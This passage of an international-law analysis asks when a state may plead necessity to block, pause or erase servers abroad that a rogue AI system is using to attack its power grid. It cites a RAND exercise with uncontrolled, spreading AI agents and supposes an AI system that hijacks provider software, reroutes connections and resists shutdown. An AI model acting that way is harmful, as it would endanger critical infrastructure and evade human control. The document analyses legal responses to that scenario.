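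A state can lose many hours trying to establish who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that shows how strongly officials want to know. Over four sessions, about 50 current and former officials and researchers played the senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a huge cyber attack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell them who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

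If the participants blamed China, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not do both, so they valued rapid attribution highly.

A state relying on self-defence must similarly identify its attacker, because it must direct its force at whoever attacked it. O'Meara concludes that if it cannot do so, it may not use force at all. A state pleading necessity can act without knowing who is responsible, which matters because, as Lahmann notes, proper attribution may not be feasible before the harm occurs.

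The week in the RAND scenario was the designers' choice and does not measure how long attribution takes. But if A waited a week in the 36-hour version, the blackout would have begun five and a half days before A learned that an AI system had caused it. In the ten-day version, A would have used 168 of its 234 hours. B could fairly object if A spent that time on attribution and never called the provider.

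State A needs some of the same facts, such as where the model runs and whether B's government is behind it, for other reasons. It can investigate these while the requests are going out.

To get around the problem, the participants in the exercise listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A's measures on its own territory fit this description well, and so does a request to the provider. Disabling servers in B is not a harmless precaution in the same way, because B is harmed if A is wrong.

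Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. The only-way requirement restrains that response, since A's uncertainty does not make the provider any less available. Participants expected international cooperation to be difficult to set up in the time they had, and wanted plans for it beforehand. Smith and colleagues studied how officials think in a two-hour discussion, not what the law requires, and all the participants considered the crisis from a US perspective. Still, A could expect its own ministers to feel the same pressures.

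### When A has caused the delay itself

A may have little time left because of its own mistakes. B could then argue that A had another way and failed to use it in time, which concerns the only-way requirement. B could also argue that A helped to cause the emergency, which is a separate ground for rejecting the plea.

The International Court of Justice considered these points separately in Hungary's case. It first listed the other means Hungary had "at that time", in 1989. It then turned to Hungary's earlier conduct. Hungary had signed the treaty in 1977 after many technical studies, asked to slow the work down in 1983, asked to speed it up in 1989, and suspended the work three months later. The Court concluded that Hungary had helped to bring about any state of necessity and could not have relied on it.

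Lahmann makes the same distinction for neglect before the danger arose. An update that A's grid operator missed last year is no longer an alternative, but missing it may count as a contribution to the emergency. He points out that a 2004 UN General Assembly resolution already called on states to set up emergency warning networks, run exercises and make contingency plans, so A could not easily claim that it had not been told to prepare.

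Paddeu and Waibel would also require some fault, such as negligence. Lahmann sees an advantage in this, because otherwise poorer states with weaker defences would lose the plea more easily than rich ones. But the Commission did not mention fault in the Commentary, and investment tribunals have disagreed about it.

Delay after the danger arises is harder to assess. Suppose the engineers report the AI system at once, but A's ministers spend 29 hours arguing about who is in charge. One hour remains before the deadline, and the provider needs six. Lahmann refers in one place to the options open when the peril became imminent, and in another to the moment when the state had to decide. The two tests give the same answer for a missing software update, but different answers for the ministers' delay. Under the first, A's plea fails because the provider was available when the engineers reported. Under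 the second, the provider could no longer help by the time A decided, so B would have to rely on A's contribution to the emergency to defeat the plea.

The first approach is better, because a government could otherwise create its own necessity by waiting. A would probably lose under either approach, since its ministers knew about the danger and did nothing. The choice matters more for small delays. If an hour's confusion at the start made A miss its chance with the provider, the delay might be too minor to count as a substantial contribution to the necessity, yet the provider was still available when the danger arose. A court could handle this fairly by counting time from when a competent government would have understood the warning.

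Time that A spends trying the alternatives should not count against it. Roscini notes that states acting in self-defence have some leeway over how quickly they respond if they were trying peaceful means first. A late discovery is not necessarily A's fault either. O'Meara explains that victims of a cyber attack often notice its effects but not the original break-in, which may have happened much earlier. If the AI system went undetected in the grid for months despite decent monitoring, and A's engineers found it two hours before the blackout, A has 75 minutes, and B cannot blame A for the months before.

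## Keeping the remote operation no wider than necessary

A may have run out of other options by the decision deadline. Suppose the AI system still controls the provider's management software, ten substations still depend on a connection that the system can use, and B's government has refused both to send police and to let A act. A then has a fair case for acting in B, but it still has to choose what to do there. Necessity excuses only what is strictly necessary, so if a smaller operation would also save the grid, the larger one is not the only way.

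Britain accepted a similar limit when it settled the *Caroline* dispute in 1842. Its envoy, Lord Ashburton, wrote that a state could set aside respect for another state's territory only "for the shortest possible period" and "within the narrowest limits". The International Law Commission quotes his letter in the Commentary.

Arimatsu and Schmitt accept that A does not have to choose a narrow operation that is much less likely to succeed. But A should be able to explain why each narrower version would not have worked, which requires knowing in some detail how the AI system uses the servers. *Active Cyber Defense* (2023), a policy paper from the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface), calls such knowledge crucial and advises governments to keep these operations as limited as possible. Its proposals are not law, but B could cite them as good practice.

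### Blocking, pausing or erasing

A's mildest option is to block the connections of the 40 servers that carry the link to the grid, as it first asked the provider to do. The machines would stay on and could continue any work that needs no connection. If the AI system could reach the grid by another route, or use the management software to undo the block, the block would fail and A would have grounds for stopping the machines altogether. Good evidence of this would be a log from earlier that night showing that when the provider cut one connection, the system opened another within minutes. Evidence that the system is very capable would not be enough, because it does not show that this block would fail.

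If A stops the servers, it can pause or erase them. A paused server keeps its data, and the provider can start it again. Erasing a server destroys its files, including the evidence of what the AI system did, and makes it easier for B to call the operation a use of force. A pause would fail if the AI system could restart the servers before the crews reached the substations. But the management software might also reload an erased server from a stored copy, so to justify erasing the servers, A would need evidence that they would stay down longer than paused ones. Such evidence might show that the AI system can restart a paused server in seconds but would need a day to copy the AI model back onto an erased one.

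There is some older support for preferring measures that the other side can recover from. In 1939 Greece argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that it could not afford to pay a debt to a Belgian company. According to the Commission's 1980 report, published by the United Nations, Belgium's lawyer was ready to accept that a state in real difficulty could suspend payment, but not that it could cancel any of the debt. That distinction resembles the one between pausing a server and erasing it.

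Necessity can sometimes excuse lasting harm. In the 1920s Greece settled refugees from Turkey on land whose Bulgarian owners had left the country, and a League of Nations inquiry concluded that Greece could no longer remove the refugees. The Commission thought that necessity could excuse this, although Greece still had to compensate the owners. Britain also destroyed the *Torrey Canyon*, but the ship had already broken into three pieces before the bombing began, so there was much less left to destroy than there would be with a working server.

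### Stopping 300 servers or cutting power to 5,000

Now suppose A has one tool that can stop the 300 servers individually and another that can cut the power to the whole building, which holds 5,000 servers. The power cut is simpler because A does not have to tell the machines apart. But the other 4,700 servers, or 94%, belong to other companies or are rented to other customers.

If stopping the 300 servers would save the grid, necessity does not cover cutting power to the other 4,700. The table is based on the assumption that the provider runs 1,200 of the 5,000 servers and other companies run the other 3,800.

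| Servers | Number | What A would have to show before stopping them |
|---|---|---|
| Those carrying the link to A's grid | 40 | Blocking their connections would not be enough |
| Others on the same account | 260 | The AI system moves the link to them when it loses the first 40 |
| Those of the provider's other customers | 900 | The system is spreading to them through the management software |
| Those of other companies | 3,800 | Nothing short of cutting power to the whole building would work |

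The provider's other 900 machines are at risk because the AI system controls the provider's management software. If that software runs all 1,200 machines, the system could move onto other customers' servers as soon as A stopped the first 300. Logs showing that it had already started programs on those servers would be good evidence for a wider operation. They would not justify stopping the other companies' 3,800 servers, which the software does not control. A should look for an intermediate option, such as cutting off only the rooms that the provider uses.

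The power cut might not be more effective. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep servers running when the mains supply fails. Servers that lose power suddenly can lose data, so A could not undo all the damage by switching the power back on.

If A cuts the power when stopping the 300 machines would have been enough, the Commission's 1980 commentary suggests that A is responsible only for the other 4,700. That is easy to apply if A sent a separate command to each machine. If A used a single switch, B can argue that the power cut was a single act and was not the only way to save the grid. A would then risk losing its plea for the 300 as well.

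If A has only the cruder tool, it should ask for help from state D, which may be able to stop the 300 without touching the rest. D's operation would also intrude on B, and Arimatsu and Schmitt find it unclear whether D could rely on A's emergency. D can lawfully help if necessity is a justification, which makes the act lawful. But if necessity is only an excuse, the act stays wrongful and only A is excused, so D might have to answer for its part. The Commentary does not settle the point. D could reasonably decline to take that risk, and A should not lose its necessity plea if D does.

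Even if only the power cut would save the grid, A cannot rely on necessity if the cut would seriously impair an essential interest of B. One of the 3,800 servers might handle B's emergency calls. In Arimatsu and Schmitt's view, if A is unsure whether the harm would be that serious, it should assume so. The Dutch government's wording, as CCDCOE quotes it, is stricter because it allows "no interference" with another state's essential interests and omits the word "seriously". A cannot weigh those interests without knowing who uses the servers, so it would have great difficulty defending a power cut made without that knowledge. For the cases A can identify, interface's *Active cyber defense operations case studies cheat sheets* sensibly suggests treating a foreign system as critical infrastructure if it would count as critical at home.

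### Customers in other countries

The building probably also serves people outside B. Stopping the servers they use may infringe B's sovereignty, but it wrongs state D only if A breaches an obligation that it owes to D. Taking a shop's website in D offline for a night probably breaches no such obligation. If D's ambulance service loses its dispatch system, D has a much better claim that A interfered with a governmental function. A would then have to meet the conditions of Article 25 towards D as well as B. Stopping only the 300 servers would avoid this problem, unless D's ambulance service uses any of them.

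State A should count foreseeable harm in state D even if it is unsure whether that harm would breach an obligation. The condition on other states' essential interests mentions only the states to which A owes the obligation, which might not include D. But the International Law Commission says that the acting state's interest must outweigh "all other considerations", on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests.

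Such harm can be hard to foresee. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyber operation that spread far beyond its intended targets in Ukraine. A would find it very hard to justify using a tool that copies itself, because A could not predict which servers the tool would reach. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung recommends that governments test such tools carefully, avoid targeting supply chains and, where possible, keep out of uninvolved countries.

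Governments wrote similar limits into the 1969 convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. Under Article V, in the text reproduced by Université Laval, a coastal state's measures must be proportionate to the damage it faces and must not "unnecessarily interfere" with the rights of the ship's flag state, third states or private persons. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* suggests the convention as a starting point for special rules on cyber emergencies. The convention does not apply to A's operation, and its standard of what is "reasonably necessary" seems less demanding than the Commentary's "strictly necessary". A could not rely on the less demanding standard, but B could fairly ask for an explanation if A took less care to protect bystanders than the convention requires of a coastal state.

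State A may also have to compensate others for their material losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open even when a plea of necessity succeeds. The Commission observed that without the possibility of compensation, a state might shift the burden of defending its interests onto an innocent third state. Many more parties could claim compensation from A if it cut power to the building than if it stopped only the 300 servers.

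### Ending the operation when the peril ends

Necessity only suspends A's obligation to B. Under Article 27, the obligation applies again "if and to the extent" that the emergency no longer exists. Norway's official position describes necessity as "temporary non-compliance", according to CCDCOE.

A should therefore work out how long it needs the servers to stay offline. Suppose A cuts the connection three hours before the expected blackout, and the crews will reach the last substation eight hours after the blackout. A needs 11 hours, and could set the block to lapse after 12. If snow delays the crews, A can check the danger again and extend the block. An indefinite block would be easier to defend if A had evidence that the AI system would lock A out of the servers after the first attempt, so that A couldn't extend a shorter block. Even then, A would have to lift the block as soon as the danger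 passed.

The words "to the extent" may require A to withdraw in stages. If a different four of the 40 servers connect to each of the ten substations, A should release 24 servers once the crews have secured six substations. A could keep those servers blocked only if it had evidence that the AI system would use them to reach the remaining four substations.

The operation has to end once the grid is safe, even if the AI system is still running. A could not keep access to the servers for another day just to investigate, because that would not help prevent the blackout. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal applied a similar rule to distress when it required France to return Major Mafart to Hao as soon as his medical emergency was over. If the system targeted A's banks the next morning, A would face a new peril and would have to consider the alternatives again.

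A must also give up its access to the servers. On the French and African view, keeping that access would be a violation, so A could not leave a hidden way back in for the next emergency. A should not have to restart the AI system when it gives up access. It can hand the paused machines back to the provider, which can decide what to do with them.

### Telling B so that it can take over

The Commission's 1980 report gives the example of a forest fire burning on both sides of a border. A state may cross the border to fight the fire if its neighbour lacks the time and means. By the same logic, it should hand over to the neighbour's fire brigade once the brigade arrives and can manage alone. Similarly, B may be unwilling to act at hour 30 but have police ready by hour 35. If A has told B nothing, B may not know there is anything to take over.

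Article 25 does not require this notice, but other rules on emergencies support giving it. ECOLEX's *International Convention relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary of the 1969 convention, says that a coastal state should notify the ship's flag state before acting, but may act at once in cases of extreme urgency. The International Law Commission notes, citing a 1935 Canadian decision, that a ship entering a foreign port in distress may still have to report to the authorities, even though the distress excuses its entry. State A would have trouble explaining why its own emergency should excuse waiting several days to give notice.

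If A fears a leak, it can wait to warn B until it has cut the connections, when a warning is much less useful to the AI system. A should then tell B which servers it has blocked, how to reverse the block and when the block will lapse. It should also say what B would have to do for A to withdraw sooner, such as unplugging the 40 servers.

If B agrees to unplug the servers within an hour, A can keep the block in place until B has finished, and should then withdraw. If B tells A to leave immediately but offers no other way to stop the commands, the grid is still in danger and A may have grounds to continue until the crews arrive. But if B reports that the block has cut off a hospital's patient records, A would have to restore the hospital's connection, even if this put the ten substations at risk again.

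## Recording the decision and defending it afterwards

After the crews have secured the last substation and A has left the servers, B may still accuse A of breaking the law. A will have to show, perhaps years later and to people who know the outcome, that it had no other way to save the grid.

A is not the sole judge of its own plea of necessity, as the International Court of Justice said in the Danube dams case. But B may be unable to take the dispute to the Court, which can decide it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* proposes neutral conciliation or arbitration after a cyber emergency, modelled on the convention adopted after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. A state could act at once, but would owe compensation if an independent arbiter later found that it had hit an uninvolved system or acted disproportionately.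 Without such an arrangement, A will probably have to defend its decision first to B's lawyers and other governments.

### What A has to prove

A party to an international case normally has to prove the facts it asserts. Because A asserts that it had no other way, it bears the burden of proof, as Egypt did in the gas case. Trade law has a similar rule for states that rely on an exception. Mavroidis describes that rule in a United Nations lecture as a guard against opportunism.

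The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be, and Article 25 does not set one. Manton suggests the balance of probabilities, under which A would have to show that, more likely than not, it had no alternative.

That is hard because A must rule out every alternative. Suppose B names four, and a court is 85% sure that each was unavailable. If the four are independent, there is a 52% chance that all were unavailable (0.85⁴), so A narrowly succeeds. If B adds a fifth that the court is also 85% sure was unavailable, the chance falls to 44% and A loses. Courts don't usually calculate like this, but the example helps to explain why *Necessity 20 Years On* calls the only-way requirement "virtually impossible to prove".

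### Three ways of judging the same decision

After asking what counts as another "way" and how well it must work, ICSID's annulment committee in *Enron* raised a third question: who decides whether the state had an alternative, and by what test? It described three possibilities:

- The tribunal decides for itself at the date of its award, with the benefit of everything that has come to light since.
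- The tribunal asks what a reasonable and suitably qualified decision-maker would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time.
- The tribunal gives the state a "margin of appreciation", meaning some latitude in judging its own situation. It asks only whether the state could reasonably have formed the opinion that it had no alternative.

A tribunal that asks what a reasonable decision-maker would have concluded can reject A's conclusion because it thinks another one was right. If the tribunal instead allows a margin of appreciation, it can accept A's plea even if it disagrees with A's conclusion, as long as that conclusion was reasonable.

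Suppose old telephone lines run to the last ten substations. If they still work, A can disconnect the substations from the network and control them by telephone. A cannot safely test the lines, because a failed switchover would itself cut the power. It decides not to use them and disables the 40 servers in B. Six months later, a repair crew finds that the lines would have worked.

| What A knew at the time | Tribunal's view at the award | Reasonable decision-maker | Margin of appreciation |
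|---|---|---|---|
| The lines were missing from all of A's plans | A fails | A passes | A passes |
| Most engineers trusted the lines, but the chief engineer had sound reasons for doubt | A fails | A probably fails | A probably passes |
| The plans showed the lines and a recent service, but nobody looked at them | A fails | A fails | A fails |

Judging at the date of the award can sometimes help A. If the repair crew found that the lines were dead, A would pass that test even if nobody had looked at the plans, because A in fact had no alternative.

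The committee did not choose between the three tests. Singh thinks it leaned towards judging the state by the circumstances at the time, and he welcomes that. The committee also noted that neither side appeared to have raised these questions before the original tribunal. A should therefore argue openly for a particular test.

It has a good basis for the second one, which matches Arimatsu and Schmitt's reasonable-state test and is close to the Commentary's rule on evidence of the peril. A margin of appreciation is harder to support. Lahmann, citing Crawford, accepts that a state needs some margin in assessing the peril, but nobody has established that it gets the same margin in deciding that it has no alternative.

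### The problem of hindsight

Paddeu and Waibel object strongly to the first test. As Lahmann summarises their argument, a judge who knows everything that happened will almost inevitably find something else the state could have done. They think the judge should ask what the state could reasonably have known when it had to decide. Hindsight bias is common, so even judges who try to ignore later knowledge find it difficult.

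Lahmann thinks this criticism applies fully to cyber emergencies, where states often have to respond too quickly to plan extensively. Suppose investigators study the paused servers for three months and discover that changing an obscure setting in A's substations would have made them ignore the AI system's commands. A could have changed the setting within its own territory, but nobody could have worked this out in 36 hours. But if the manufacturer's manual described the setting, B isn't relying on hindsight when it asks why A's engineers didn't read it.

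If courts used everything that came to light later, states might also have an incentive to destroy evidence. In the example, the investigators could find the setting only because A had paused the servers instead of erasing them.

Manton would still allow later evidence, to protect an innocent B from A's mistakes. But A may owe B compensation even if its plea succeeds, and that could address much of this concern. A court could then judge A by what A knew at the time.

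### Making the other side name an alternative

Singh worries that a state with the full burden of proof may have to disprove any number of hypothetical alternatives. He would have a tribunal proceed in three steps:

1. It examines what the state did at the time to identify alternatives.
2. It decides whether those efforts were reasonable, given how serious and how close the peril was.
3. It then requires the other side to identify a particular alternative that the state should have known about and considered.

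B could then no longer win by saying, as the *Sempra* tribunal did, that there are always many approaches to a crisis. It would have to say, for example, that A should have used the telephone lines. Singh concedes that the third step is new and that asking for reasonable efforts leads back to a soft and uncertain standard.

Trade law offers a partial parallel. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a state that challenges another's regulation must make an initial case that a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. But that state is trying to prove a breach, whereas A has already breached its obligation to B and wants to be excused. It is therefore harder to justify requiring B to help show whether A had an alternative.

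B may also lack the information it needs. It knows whether its own police were free that night, but not whether A's substations have old telephone lines. Singh's approach would be fair only if A first disclosed its search in enough detail for B to see what was missing.

Singh does not make clear how much B would then have to prove, since he writes of both "demonstrating" alternatives and identifying them. Asking B only to name a realistic alternative would be more reasonable, because A has the engineers and equipment and so is better placed to show whether that alternative would have failed.

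### Following a plan made in advance

Lahmann's proposal to give A the benefit of the doubt for following an emergency plan would also ease A's burden of proof. If the plan was good enough, a court could start by assuming that the operation abroad was a last resort. Lahmann wants A to follow the plan transparently but does not say that A must publish it.

Even a gradual plan could suit A too well. *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* describes the German interior ministry's model, which has several stages. In the first two, officials use purely defensive measures, such as firewalls or diverting the attacker's data. In the third, they gather evidence to identify the attacker, which comes close to hacking back. In the fourth, they enter the attacking systems to delete stolen data. In the last, they may destroy servers, for instance by disabling the cooling so that components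 melt.

None of these stages, as Lahmann describes them, involves contacting the provider or the host government. A state could therefore follow the model and destroy a server that its owner would have switched off if asked. Lahmann's 2023 proposal partly fixes this, because it would normally include notifying the host state as a step.

A plan should count in A's favour only if it puts requests to the provider and the host government before any operation abroad, and explains what evidence officials need before they move to the next stage. A could publish the outline so that other governments can object before an emergency, while keeping the technical details secret from attackers. If A was unwilling to let B follow the same plan against servers in A, that would count against the plan.

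A's plan may also help B. If the plan tells officials to contact the companies that carry the data centre's traffic, and the officials don't, B can cite it to argue that A missed an alternative. A should record its reasons whenever it departs from the plan.

### Replacing "only way" with "reasonable means"

Singh and Lahmann would change how a court checks whether A had an alternative. In a 2020 article that Lahmann discusses, Martins Paparinskis suggested that state practice might gradually change the requirement itself, so that a state would only need to have used "reasonable means" against the peril.

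A test of reasonable means would give A more freedom than a margin of appreciation, which still requires A to have reasonably believed that it had no alternative. Under the test, A could know of an alternative and decide not to use it. For example, if the provider's lawyer needed five hours and A had 30 hours left, A might argue that breaking into the servers at once was reasonable.

Lahmann does not find the prediction far-fetched, given the trouble many governments had early in the Covid-19 pandemic. But he sees no sign that states have begun to make this change, and he doubts that they should. Paddeu and Waibel's case for relaxing the requirement is strongest where nobody can even estimate the chances that a measure will work, and A's engineers can usually make that estimate.

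The main objection to a looser test is that states would abuse it. Robert Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012) argues that the oldest precedents all concerned threats to a state's security. Article 25 already protects any "essential interest", a broader phrase that may be stretched in practice. If states also had only to show that their response was reasonable, little would keep the plea exceptional.

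The danger is greater in cyberspace because emergencies there are likely to recur. Lahmann warned in 2020 that frequent use of an emergency rule can gradually make the exception normal. States with strong cyber forces would gain most from a looser test.

### The record A should keep

Whichever test a court applies, A will need evidence of what it knew and did before the decision deadline. For each option, officials should write down whom they contacted and when, the reply, the estimated chance of success, the reason for rejecting the option and what they still did not know. The table shows such a record for the running example, with times in hours from the engineers' first warning. The figures are again illustrative.

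| Option | Contact and time | Reply or result | Estimated chance | Why A rejected it | What A did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating or staffing all substations | Grid operator, hour 0 | 170 isolated by hour 6; crews can reach 20 more in time | 95% for these 190, under 5% for the last ten | Crews cannot secure the last ten until hour 44 | Whether retired operators live near them |
| Filtering the traffic | Grid operator, hour 0 | Commands stopped, then returned at hour 2 | 60% | The system had taken over an approved computer | How many other approved computers it controls |
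| Stopping the model | Developer, hour 1 | It cannot switch off a published model | 10% | The developer has no access to revoke | Whether someone had modified the model |
| Disconnecting the 40 servers | Provider's security desk, hour 1 | Reported them off at hour 7, but commands continued | 80% | The system controls the management software | Whether the provider can regain control in time |
| Unplugging the cables | Data centre's owner, hour 8 | Refused to open without police instructions | 90% if a technician gets in | No access to the building | Whether anyone was already inside |
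| Cutting the carriers' connections | Two carriers, hour 9 | One blocked the servers; the other wanted a court order | 40% | Commands moved to the second carrier | Whether a court in B could act that night |
| Police help or consent | B's ministry, hours 1 and 8 | Refused both at hour 12 and again at hour 27 | 50% | B's decision was final | Why B refused |
| Help from other states | C and D, hour 3 | C telephoned the provider; D had no suitable tool | 20% | Neither could stop the commands | Whether another state had a tool |

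Officials should write down each estimate before they know the result. The 80% estimate for the provider may look embarrassing once the shutdown has failed, but it shows that A seriously tried a promising option. If A had given every rejected option a 5% chance, B would suspect that A had filled in the figures afterwards. Officials should also record disagreements, such as the chief engineer's doubts about the telephone lines, and the evidence on each side. A will have to show much of this record to B, so it should keep intelligence sources in a separate file.

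A needs similar notes on its own operation. They should explain why it expected a 75% chance of success, why it chose to block the 40 servers, and why a smaller operation would not have worked. Just before the operation starts, an official should add a final entry confirming that the commands are still arriving and that B has not changed its mind.

The list of unknowns is also useful before the deadline. At hour 10, an official who sees the question about retired operators could ask the grid company's pension office for their addresses. If two of them live close enough to run three of the ten substations by hand, A can protect those three within its own territory and plead necessity only for the other seven. If nobody asks, B may later name the two operators as the alternative that A missed.
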